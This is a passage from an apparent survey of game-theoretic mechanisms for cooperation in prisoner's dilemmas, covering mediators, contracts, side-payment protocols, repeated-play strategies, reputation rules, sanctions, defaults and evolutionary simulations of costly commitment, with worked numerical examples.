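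That holds even when the best outcome requires a sacrifice from one player. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) gives an example in which any number of equal computing jobs, say ten, choose between two machines. The first machine delays every job on it by slightly more than 1. The second delays each job by 1 if all ten use it and otherwise causes no delay. Each job does better on the second machine whatever the others do, so all ten use it and the total delay is 10. A mediator can pick one job at random and send it to the first machine, which cuts the total delay to slightly more than 1 and each job's expected delay to about 0.1. If a job refuses the mediator, the mediator sends all the others to the second machine, and that job waits at least 1.

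A lottery works here because every job runs the same risk, but it may not work when the jobs are unequal. In another example from Davis and colleagues, one job has size 1 and the other about 2.41. The fast machine's delay equals the total size of the jobs on it, and the slow machine's delay is 3.83 times that total. The total delay, weighted by job size, is lowest when the small job uses the slow machine and the large job uses the fast one. The small job then waits 3.83, but it can insist on the fast machine and wait at most 3.41, even if the large job is there too, so it won't delegate to a mediator that sends it to the slow machine. The best mediated equilibrium has a total delay 21 per cent above the minimum, which is the worst case for two jobs when delay grows in proportion to load. When delay doesn't grow in proportion to load and the jobs are unequal, the best mediator may do no better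 than the best ordinary equilibrium.

An example from Tewolde and colleagues shows the obstacle more clearly. Agent A can either earn 1 for itself or do work that earns agent B 10 and A nothing. A can secure 1 alone, so it won't delegate to a mediator that might have it work for B. B would be willing to pay A to do the work, but a mediator only chooses moves and can't arrange the payment. If B can bind itself to pay A 5 for the work, each ends up with 5.

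### A contract in the same matrix

A contract leaves agents free to act as they like and moves payoffs between them afterwards. In the earlier example, a defector owed the other agent 1.5. If the payment is t, the matrix becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| A defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

When both defect, both pay and the payments cancel.

Against a cooperator, A does better by cooperating if 2 > 3 − t, and against a defector if t > 1. The two conditions are equivalent, so cooperation is dominant when the payment t exceeds 1. At exactly 1, the agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In other prisoner's dilemmas the two conditions can differ. In the notation of Todorov and colleagues, the payment must then exceed both T − R and P − S. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation (R), 5 for a lone defector (T), 0 for its victim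 (S) and 1 for mutual defection (P), it must exceed 2.

Selfish agents sign the contract because it raises their payoff from 1 to 2. If both cooperate, neither pays anything, so a larger penalty costs them nothing unless one makes a mistake.

### Why one proposer is enough

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result. Their games can have many states, all visible to every agent, and each agent's action can affect everyone's rewards and the next state. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract. If everyone accepts, it stays in force for the whole game, and otherwise they play the original game. A contract can include a fee on signing and a transfer for every combination of state and actions, as long as the transfers always sum to zero.

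Suppose the proposer may choose any such contract with transfers up to the most an agent could earn in the entire game. The theorem states that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is then jointly optimal, meaning it maximizes the agents' total payoff. The proof has four steps, shown here for the standard example with A as proposer.

1. A can't get more than 3. B can refuse and get 1, so it rejects any contract that would leave it with less. The two agents can earn at most 4 together, which leaves at most 3 for A.
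2. Some contract gives A exactly 3. It requires both agents to cooperate, charges whoever deviates more than the deviation could gain, and makes B pay a signing fee of 1. Both then cooperate, so A gets 2 + 1 and B gets 2 − 1.
3. B accepts this contract even though it would get 1 either way. Suppose it refused. A could lower the fee to 0.99, and B would then prefer to sign. But a fee of 0.995 would be better for A, and 0.999 better still. A would have no best offer, and in an equilibrium every agent must be playing a best response. So B can't refuse in equilibrium.
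4. A therefore gets 3 in every equilibrium. Since B never accepts less than 1, the total must be 4, which is possible only if both cooperate.

The same argument works with more agents, where the proposer gets the highest possible total minus what the others would receive without a contract. It also works if the same agent can make new proposals during the game.

### What the theorem takes for granted

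In the proof, A takes the whole gain, and B ends up with 1, the same as after mutual defection. The contract with a payment of 1.5 and no signing fee gives each agent 2, but a proposer free to choose any contract wouldn't offer it. A designer could ban signing fees, which does no harm in the standard example because the simpler contract still secures cooperation.

In other settings, limits on transfers can reduce the total reward. Christoffersen and colleagues describe an ambulance stuck behind a line of cars. At each time step, the ambulance loses 100 and each car loses 1. The cars lose by giving way, so they do it only if they are compensated. If transfers are capped too low, the ambulance stays in the queue.

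The result can also fail when two agents can both propose contracts. The first may use its contract to steer the game towards a state where it is in a better position to reject the other's later offer. Christoffersen and colleagues construct a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the right to propose passes from one agent to the other. In equilibrium, the first contract makes one agent cooperate while the other defects, for a joint payoff of 3 in standard units instead of 4. Giving both agents a turn to propose therefore reduces efficiency in this game, even if it seems fairer.

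The contract must also identify who deviated. If it can refer only to states and not to actions, each agent's deviation has to lead to states that neither the agreed plan nor anyone else's deviation could produce. For example, if two agents share the job of cleaning a river and it stays dirty, an enforcer can't tell from the river's condition which of them shirked. If the penalty is a transfer between the parties rather than a fine paid to an outsider, each party also gains by persuading the enforcer that the other defected.

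The model also assumes that nobody can break a contract, but real agents can refuse to pay or run out of money. To reproduce the standard example without that assumption, each agent would have to deposit more than 1 with a third party before moving, and the third party would need to know what both agents did.

### Gifts and one-sided promises

Some researchers have tried weaker tools, such as gifting, which lets an agent give away part of its reward during play without committing to do so beforehand. If B cooperates in the hope of a gift, A does better by keeping everything, and B can foresee this. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. They also discuss contracts in which agents bind themselves to particular actions without payment. These contracts would work in the standard example, where both agents gain by committing to cooperate,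 but no agent would agree to give up its 1 point so that B could earn 10.

Binding commitments to pay look more promising. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent commits to pay the other 1 for cooperating. With the standard payoffs, an agent that defects against a cooperator then gets 2, and the cooperator gets 1. The defector would also have got 2 by cooperating, so it no longer gains by defecting, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the new game.

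Each agent writes its promise alone, so each can gain by promising less. Suppose both promise 1.1 to make cooperation strictly better. If B reduces its promise to 1.05, A will still cooperate, and B gets 2.05 while A gets 1.95. A can do the same. Once both promises fall to 1, each agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so cooperation is only barely an equilibrium.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Suppose the payoffs are again 3, 5, 0 and 1, and each agent promises 2.1 for the other's cooperation, which is enough to make cooperation dominant. B can do better by promising A 10 if B itself cooperates, and 1.1 if B defects while A cooperates. B would now lose so much by cooperating that A knows it will defect. A gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and B gets 3.9. Either agent can secure nearly 4 this way, whatever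 the other promises. Mutual cooperation yields only 6 in total, so it can't give both agents that much. In the standard example, the same strategy yields slightly less than 2, which is why mutual cooperation is only just an equilibrium there.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie analysed promises of side payments in 2005, and Tewolde and colleagues cite them for the conclusion that unilateral side payments don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Side payments can even worsen the outcome of games that have a good equilibrium without them. Geffner and colleagues give the example of two drivers heading towards each other. The best joint outcome is for the first to swerve, which gives it 1 and the second driver 2. But the first driver can commit to paying the second 20 if this happens. It will then never swerve, so the second driver has to. The first gets 2 and the second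 gets nothing, so the total falls from 3 to 2. The first driver never has to pay the 20, which serves only as a threat, and the second driver has no chance to refuse it.

### Promises in small steps

One remedy is to let every agent cancel the whole package of promises after seeing it. Geffner and colleagues show that this works, but they consider it unrealistic because it lets agents void each other's binding commitments. Their own protocol has many rounds. In each round, every agent can add promises, up to a small cap, to pay another agent or to destroy some of its own payoff. Everyone sees these promises, and another round follows only if all agents agree. Otherwise, the existing promises remain in force and the agents play the game.

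In the standard example, with each promise capped at 0.1, A and B could each promise in every round to destroy 0.1 of their own payoff if they end up as the lone defector. After ten rounds a lone defector would keep only 2, and an eleventh round makes cooperating strictly better than defecting against a cooperator. If either agent departs from this schedule, the other ends the process and both defect. The cap makes this threat credible because an agent facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and no single promise of 0.1 can change which is better. With unlimited promises, an agent could change the payoffs enough in one move to remove the punishment.

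Geffner and colleagues prove that this approach works in any finite game that has a suitable equilibrium to fall back on. If the cap is small enough, the agents can reach any division of the highest possible total that gives each of them more than the fallback. In the standard example, they can split the total evenly, with 2 each, or very unevenly. The payments can also compensate an agent for a loss. In one of their games, the best outcome gives the first agent 10 and the second -3, while the fallback gives both 0. The first agent promises the second 1 more in each of six rounds, so the first ends up with 4 and the second with 3.

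The fallback is suitable if small changes in payoffs can't destroy it, which is true of most equilibria. If small changes can destroy it, the protocol may do harm. In one example, both agents get 5 in the original equilibrium, but the first agent can remove that equilibrium with a single small promise and then stop the process. The first agent then gets about 9, and the other gets 2.

This protocol needs more rounds as the cap shrinks, and the agents still have to agree on how to divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal shares, that applies unless the agents explicitly choose something else. Inefficient equilibria remain possible, but none can be much worse than the original game because any agent can stop after the first small step.

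### When nobody signs

In Tewolde and colleagues' procedure, every agent proposes a mediator or a contract, and an approval vote selects one. The agents then decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to accept the winning contract. Tewolde and colleagues prove, as part of Theorem 1, that under either mechanism the agents can obtain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the payoffs of any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the standard example, they can get 2 each instead of 1.

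To prove this for mediators, Tewolde and colleagues have all agents propose the same mediator, approve no other, and delegate to it only if it wins. The mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects otherwise. An agent that departs from this plan ends up with the payoff from mutual defection. The proof for contracts follows the same pattern, using a contract that lets each cooperator collect a large sum from every other agent. If all cooperate, the payments cancel.

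Tewolde and colleagues warn that universal defection remains an equilibrium under both mediators and contracts. An agent gains nothing by delegating to a mediator if the other agent never delegates. A signed contract makes cooperation dominant, so contracts can fail only before they take effect. If both agents plan to reject every contract, neither can change the outcome by accepting one, because a contract takes effect only if both accept it.

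This seems to contradict Christoffersen and colleagues' result that every equilibrium is jointly optimal. Their proof assumes that an agent accepts any offer that would leave it strictly better off, which is correct if that agent's answer decides whether the contract takes effect. But in their formal model all agents, including the proposer, answer at the same time, and a single rejection blocks the contract. Mutual rejection is therefore an equilibrium there too, and subgame perfection doesn't rule it out, because no agent could gain by changing its answer alone. The theorem needs the further assumption that agents answer as though their own answer could be decisive.

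That assumption is reasonable for an agent that sees any chance the other will accept, since it loses nothing by accepting a good contract that the other refuses. It may also hold fairly often in practice, as contracts produced more cooperation than any other mechanism Tewolde and colleagues tested on language models.

A designer can prevent mutual refusal from being an equilibrium by having the agents answer one after another. If the others have accepted, the last agent knows that its acceptance will bring the contract into force, so the earlier ones can count on it to accept a good offer. With two agents, it is enough to treat A's proposal as A's signature. B then accepts anything that gives it more than 1 point, but A can again demand 3 of the 4 points. Tewolde and colleagues also note that some forms of contracting exclude the inefficient equilibria but divide the gains unequally.

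## Theory of repeated play, sanctions and defaults

Mediators and contracts need an outsider that the agents trust to act for them or to enforce payments. Agents that interact repeatedly can cooperate without one, because each can stop cooperating with a partner that defects.

### Permanent retaliation

Suppose A and B each cooperate until either of them defects, and from then on both defect in every round. Let δ be the continuation probability. If A keeps cooperating, it expects 2 in this round, 2δ from the next, 2δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

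2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so cooperating is at least as good only if the agents expect at least one later round on average. At a continuation probability of 0.8, which Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. For other payoffs, the threshold for the continuation probability is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat is credible because an agent that expects its partner to defect forever can do no better than defect too. Above the threshold, these strategies are therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

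Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so A has to guess what B will do. Say A thinks B uses permanent retaliation with probability x and otherwise always defects. At a continuation probability of 0.8, choosing permanent retaliation over constant defection gains A 3 if B uses it too and loses A 1 if B always defects, so retaliation is better if x is above 1/4. At 0.6, the gain is only 0.5, so x must be above 2/3.

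Experiments with people are consistent with this theory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and found that cooperation was high only when it was a good bet despite uncertainty about what the other player would do. The effect of the continuation probability also grew with experience. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising this probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first repeated game. By their fifteenth game, the same increase raised it from 20 to 81 per cent.

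### When the end is in sight

Cooperation unravels backwards from a known last round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a known upper limit on the number of rounds has the same effect. A shopkeeper and a customer can work out that they will never make more than a trillion transactions, so the same reasoning applies backwards from the trillionth. With a constant continuation probability there is no such limit, because another round is always possible.

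The backward-induction argument assumes that each agent expects the other to defect in the next round, even after a long run of cooperation that the argument rules out. A little doubt about this can make cooperating the better choice. Suppose A thinks B either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. With n rounds left, A can play tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect. Compared with defecting throughout, this gains n − 1 against tit-for-tat and loses 1 against a constant defector, so it is the better strategy if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/n. With ten rounds left, the break-even chance is 10 per cent. People playing long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the final few rounds.

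### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants had all seen the first results. But its success depends on which programs it plays against, and in a close replication some twenty years later it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

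If B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating now costs A 1 and secures B's cooperation in the next round, which is worth 2 to A if there is a next round. A therefore cooperates if 2δ is at least 1, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. But the threat to retaliate is less believable. If A defects once by mistake and both then follow tit-for-tat, they take turns exploiting each other. At a continuation probability of 0.8, B expects about 8.3 from retaliating and 10 from overlooking the mistake. Tit-for-tat is therefore not generally subgame-perfect.

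*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that mistakes inevitably turn permanent retaliation into constant defection. If each agent errs in 1 per cent of rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and both agents get about 1 per round from then on. Two tit-for-tat players do somewhat better. Each error starts or ends a run of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff approaches the mean of the four payoffs, 1.5. This happens at any error rate, however small, because rarer errors only slow the decline.

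One remedy is for B to forgive some defections. Suppose B always cooperates after A cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after A defects. By cooperating now, A raises B's chance of cooperating next time from q to 1, so cooperation pays if

2δ(1 − q) ≥ 1, or q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

In a very long game, B can forgive up to half of all defections. At a continuation probability of 0.8 it can forgive up to three in eight, and at 0.5 it can't forgive any. These limits come from Wolfe and Plotkin's condition on reciprocity, adjusted for the chance that the game ends.

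Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. In the standard example, a player who always defects against this strategy alternates between payoffs of 3 and 1. These average 2, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 3 comes first, so defecting is slightly better in any game that might end.

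People also seem to do well by forgiving. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which their moves sometimes differed from what they intended. When cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection.

### What a reputation must record

If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. The victim can respond by defecting against everyone it meets next, and its new partners can do the same, until the defection spreads back to the agent that started it. But a mistaken defection spreads too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied versions of this strategy that tolerate some errors. Even then, errors and larger gains from defecting reduced welfare faster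 than in a fixed pair. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, argues that large groups realistically need sanctions aimed at individuals, which require much more information.

The simplest record lists only an agent's own past actions. With such records, a rule of cooperating with partners that have good records and defecting against the rest fails in the standard example. Cooperating reduces an agent's payoff by 1, and both this loss and the improvement in the agent's record are the same whoever the partner is. An agent that strictly prefers to cooperate with good partners therefore strictly prefers to cooperate with bad ones too, so no agent punishes defectors.

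*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that records of an agent's own defections can sustain cooperation when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In the model, agents treat a partner as good while its count of recorded defections is below a limit. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3 and its victim gets −1.5 instead of 0. Defecting then gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, so an agent may give up 0.5 to protect its record but not 2.5. With these payoffs, the share of cooperators can reach about 71 per cent when agents live long and errors are rare.

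In the standard example, the record has to show whom an agent defected against. Otherwise, an agent that refuses to help a defector loses its good reputation, while one that helps everyone keeps it. Researchers call these unconditional cooperators second-order free riders because they leave punishment to others. They do no direct harm, but as they replace the agents that punish, defectors find more partners to exploit.

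Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, compares rules for assigning reputations, including these three:

| What the agent did | Score actions only | Stern-judging | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good |
| Refused a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

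Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that the second rule, which protects agents that punish defectors and penalises agents that help them, emerged in evolutionary simulations. To apply it, an observer has to know the reputation of the judged agent's partner, which depends on the reputations of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues' proof for reputation relies on this longer history. With records of agents' own actions alone, they prove only a Nash equilibrium, in which the threat to punish may not be credible.

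Observers may also disagree about who is good. If A thinks C is bad and refuses to help it, an observer who thinks C is good will count A as a defector. In Okada's model, cooperation under stern-judging collapsed once agents formed their own opinions, even though errors occurred only 1 per cent of the time. The generous rule kept cooperation stable, even when the benefit of helping was only 1.2 times its cost. Some unconditional cooperators survive under this rule, but enough agents still refuse to help defectors to keep them out of the population.

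All of this assumes that the records are honest and that an agent can't escape a bad one by taking a new name. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers used to answer bad ratings with bad ratings of their own, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. eBay stopped sellers from doing this in 2008. Letting agents choose what to disclose can be worse. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, proves that sufficiently long-lived players in a prisoner's dilemma almost always defect when they have this choice.

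### How large a sanction must be

A fine doesn't require future meetings. If an enforcer catches a defection with probability p and charges a fine f, the defector expects to pay pf, so in the standard example the fine outweighs the gain from defecting when

pf > 1.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, pf must exceed both T − R and P − S. If the enforcer also wrongly fines cooperators with probability e, deterrence depends on the difference between the two risks of being fined, and the condition becomes (p − e)f > 1.

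| Chance of catching a defection | Fine must exceed | Fine must exceed if cooperators face a 5% chance of a wrongful fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.22 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | No fine is enough |

A large fine can make up for weak detection only if agents can pay it. A fine of 10 won't deter an agent with only 5 to lose. Large fines also do more harm to cooperators who are fined by mistake. With a 10 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful fine, a fine of 20 costs a cooperator an average of 1 per round, which leaves it with 1, the same as under mutual defection.

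Permanent retaliation works like a fine equal to the expected number of later rounds. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the fine is 4, which can deter defection if the partner notices at least a quarter of defections.

### Graduated sanctions

A fixed fine is the same for a first mistake as for a tenth offence. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that lasting institutions for managing shared resources tend to punish according to the seriousness and context of a violation. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, models a penalty that grows with each defection. Harré's payoffs are years in jail, and subtracting them from 3 gives the payoffs in the standard example. Each agent has a counter k of its defections, and a defection lowers its payoff by a further λk, where λ sets the severity. Once λk is above 1, cooperation is dominant for that agent.

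With λ at 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 when the counter stands at 1, 0.8 at 2 and 1.2 at 3. The net gain from defecting is therefore 0.6, then 0.2, then −0.2. An agent that errs once receives only a small penalty, but one that keeps defecting soon has reason to stop.

In this example, forward-looking agents have no reason to avoid the two lightly punished defections, although Harré expects them to because penalties accumulate. The higher penalty applies only if an agent defects again, so an agent can defect twice, then cooperate and never incur it. Deterring the first two defections requires something more, such as a partner that retaliates. Harré also suggests letting the counter fall over time, which would forgive old mistakes but also make the penalty for occasional defection light again.

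### Who pays for punishment

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the two agents' total payoff from 2 to 4 per round. If monitoring and enforcement take more than 2 per round from that total, the agents are better off without them. Harré includes these deductions in a model where organisations copy successful rules, so a rule that secures cooperation can still disappear if monitoring and enforcing it takes too much from the payoff.

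Sanctions also require somebody willing to pay for them. Refusing to cooperate with a defector saves an agent 1 in that round, so the cost of this punishment comes later, through lost cooperation or a damaged reputation. A fine costs the punisher immediately. Suppose any member of a group can pay 0.5 to have a defector fined. Everyone benefits if this deters future defections, but only one member pays, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. Punishing members who don't punish raises the same problem, because somebody has to pay for that too.

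A central enforcer funded by all the agents avoids this, as long as they can't opt out of funding it. Tit-for-tat needs no central enforcer, but the agents lose payoff in the rounds they spend being exploited or retaliating. Harré adds that tit-for-tat has to spread from agent to agent, whereas a central rule can apply to everyone at once.

### What a default can change

Defection remains the dominant strategy in the one-shot game even when cooperation is the prefilled option. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about a third party that only recommends moves.

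A default can still matter if changing it lowers the agent's payoff. In the standard example the loss has to exceed 1, as does a fine that an agent is certain to pay. Finding the right setting may take a person real effort, but a program that only has to change one field probably loses almost nothing unless the designer adds a fee or a delay.

Defaults can also change what agents expect of each other. If A knows that B faces the same preselected option, A may infer that B will probably keep it. The default may also act as a focal point, an option that stands out and so helps agents coordinate without an agreement. Neither effect helps in the one-shot dilemma, where defecting gains 1 whatever A expects, but expectations matter in repeated play. At a continuation probability of 0.8, A needed to think B more than 25 per cent likely to use permanent retaliation, so a default that raised its estimate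 from 20 to 30 per cent would change its best choice. Talking beforehand may have a similar effect. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a separate threshold for games where players can talk first, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in laboratory experiments.

Whether a default lasts among maximisers therefore depends on what it selects. The table uses the mediator and the contract from the previous section to show an agent's gain from abandoning each of four defaults and defecting.

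| Default | Gain from leaving if the other agent stays | Gain from leaving if the other agent has left and defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in a one-shot game | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate to the mediator | −1 | 0 |
| Sign the contract with a payment of 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permanent retaliation, continuation probability 0.8 | −3 | 1 |

An agent never gains by leaving a default to delegate, so this default, unlike a default to cooperate, doesn't depend on laziness or inattention. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but with this default the agents would have to leave the cooperative equilibrium to reach it.

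A default to sign a contract works in the same way. If silence counts as acceptance, two agents that do nothing have a contract, so the default could prevent the mutual refusal that can stop contracts from taking effect. But whoever sets the default can also choose how to divide the gain. If the preselected contract requires B to pay A a signing fee of 0.9, A gets 2.9 and B gets 1.1, and B still does better by signing than by refusing.

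## Evolutionary simulations of costly commitment

Arranging the contracts discussed so far doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, yet agents could still end up in an equilibrium where nobody signs. Evolutionary simulations subtract from an agent's payoff when it arranges an agreement, and track whether agents that accept this loss can spread through a population that includes defectors.

### How selection works

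Each agent in such a simulation has a fixed strategy, such as "always defect", and earns an average payoff from meeting the others. At each step the program picks two agents at random. The first copies the second's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s × d)),

where d is the second agent's payoff minus the first's and s is the strength of selection. If the second earns 1 more, the first copies it 52 per cent of the time when s is 0.1 and 73 per cent of the time when s is 1. Occasionally an agent mutates, which means that it switches to a random strategy. Poor strategies sometimes take over by luck, so researchers usually report how much of the time the population spends with each strategy.

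None of these agents reasons about the game. A reinforcement learner compares its results with its own earlier ones, while an imitator compares itself with another agent and can only copy what that agent already does. Selection therefore models firms that replace their agents with copies of a more profitable rival's agents better than it models one agent adapting to its partner. Researchers can also simulate selection with language models instead of fixed strategies.

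### Paying to arrange an agreement

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) simulates 100 agents that meet in pairs for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The paper's payoffs are 1 lower than in the standard example, so the figures here add 1. A proposer offers its partner an agreement to cooperate and pays an arrangement cost *a* if the partner accepts. A partner that accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation *t*. If the partner refuses, the two don't play and each gets 1, the same as from mutual defection. When two proposers meet, only one pays, so each pays *a*/2 on average.

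Proposers compete with four other strategies:

- Cooperators accept any agreement and always cooperate, but never propose one.
- Defectors refuse every agreement and always defect.
- Fake committers accept and then defect.
- Commitment free-riders cooperate if another agent pays to arrange an agreement, and otherwise defect.

With an arrangement cost of 0.25 and compensation of 4, which Han and colleagues use in one of their main simulations, the agent choosing the row gets the following:

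| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| Cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defector | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake committer | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free-rider | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A free-rider does better against a proposer than another proposer does, because it never gives up any payoff to arrange an agreement. But two free-riders get only 1 each, since neither arranges one.

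To find out which of two strategies selection favours, Han and colleagues suppose that half of a large population plays each. The strategy that earns more in this mixture is risk-dominant, and a single newcomer playing it is more likely to take over a population of the other strategy than the reverse. Against free-riders, a proposer's two payoffs add up to (2 − a/2) + (2 − a) and a free-rider's to 2 + 1, so proposers win if

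a < 2/3.

The same comparison with fake committers gives

t > 1 + 3a/4.

At an arrangement cost of 0.25, compensation must therefore exceed about 1.19. Raising it far above that adds little, because the remaining threat comes from agents that never break an agreement. When the arrangement cost rises above 2/3, free-riders start to take over, followed by defectors.

Selection can favor commitment proposers even when compensation is too low to make cooperation dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, a contract payment had to exceed 2 to make cooperation dominant. For proposers to be risk-dominant over fake committers, compensation has to exceed the average of the two gains from defecting (1.5) plus three quarters of the arrangement cost.

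Even when both conditions hold, cooperators can displace proposers by avoiding the arrangement cost. Various kinds of defectors then exploit the cooperators, and proposers displace the defectors. If the arrangement cost is low, the population still consists entirely of proposers most of the time.

### Sharing the cost

Proposers can also require their partners to pay half the arrangement cost, so a free-rider must pay its share or go without the agreement. Han and colleagues find that this raises the limit on the arrangement cost from 2/3 to 2 and lowers the required compensation to 1 + a/4. As the cost approaches 2, however, two agents that share it each end up with only slightly more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so a population could cooperate almost all the time and gain very little from it.

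Han and colleagues also compared agreements with costly punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to penalise a defector without a prior agreement. When punishing cost the punisher about 0.05, the penalty had to be about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. Agreements also can't be used to punish cooperators, because only agents that accept one and break it owe anything. But when both the cost and the penalty were large, punishment worked better, since it also penalised the free-riders that were undermining the proposers.

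Agents can also avoid free-riding by arranging agreements only when they are needed. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, find that recognising a partner's intentions can help where costly commitments alone fail.

### When free-riders keep defectors out

The 2013 analysis assumes that mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over before the next appears, so it can't detect strategies that survive only in combination. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) uses a method that allows for mixed populations and finds that proposers and free-riders often coexist. With the standard payoffs and an arrangement cost of 0.25, its formula gives a mixture of about 86 per cent proposers and 14 per cent free-riders.

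Free-riders help proposers spread if proposers have to pay before they know whether the partner will accept, as when a firm hires a lawyer to draft a contract that the other side may reject. A proposer then gets only 0.75 from meeting a defector, so a few proposers can't establish themselves among defectors. Free-riders can, because they earn exactly what defectors earn until a proposer arrives. Once free-riders make up more than a quarter of such a population, a proposer earns more than 1 on average and can spread. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed free-riders from this version of the model, defectors took over. When proposers paid only after acceptance, removing free-riders left a population made up entirely of proposers.

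In repeated games, agents pay the arrangement cost once and benefit over many rounds, so paying it up front matters much less. At a continuation probability of 0.9, proposers no longer needed free-riders, and cooperation was usually higher without them. Mistakes are the bigger problem. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found that agents defected in the remaining encounters after an agreement was broken, but that a costly apology could save the agreement. The apology must cost enough to be sincere. In the 2017 model, if it cost less than roughly the cost of cooperating (1 in the standard example), agents that accepted agreements, defected and then apologised took over the population.

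### Agents that may decline to play

Han and colleagues' proposers walk away only when a partner refuses their terms. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) lets every agent walk away, even after making an agreement. Two agents first decide whether to commit, and if both accept, each pays an arrangement cost. They then cooperate, defect or exit. If either exits, both get a fixed payoff, which Song and Han varied from 1 (the payoff for mutual defection) to 2 (the payoff for mutual cooperation). A strategy specifies whether an agent commits and what it does with and without an agreement, which makes 18 strategies. The population again has 100 agents, and s is 0.1.

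Breaking an agreement carries no penalty in this model. The option to exit made agents slightly more willing to commit, except when the exit payoff was very high. But cooperation fell to nearly zero as soon as agreements cost anything. Most agents exited instead, and they did so more often as the exit payoff rose.

Song and Han then added an institution that rewards agents for keeping agreements. Under a strict rule, only committed agents that cooperate get the reward. With an exit payoff of 1.1, a reward above about 0.75 moved the population from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, even when agreements were expensive. At that level, a committed agent still gains 0.25 by defecting, so cooperation isn't its best reply. Cooperation can still spread because committed defectors pay for agreements that none of them keeps, which makes a population of them easy to displace.

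A flexible rule also rewards committed agents that exit. An agent that plans to exit therefore gains by committing beforehand if its partner also commits and the reward exceeds the arrangement cost. With a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5, it collects 0.4 on top of the exit payoff without ever cooperating. These strategies spread as the exit payoff rose, and the flexible rule produced less cooperation than the strict one.

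With a reward of 0.5 or less, however, the flexible rule gave the population a higher total payoff than the strict rule across a wide range of exit payoffs, because it let agents take a good outside option. The strict rule did better when agreements cost more. Under both rules, a high-cost agreement could leave a mostly cooperative population worse off than mutual defection would have, and a designer who measured only the cooperation rate would miss this loss.

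### Reputation in place of compensation

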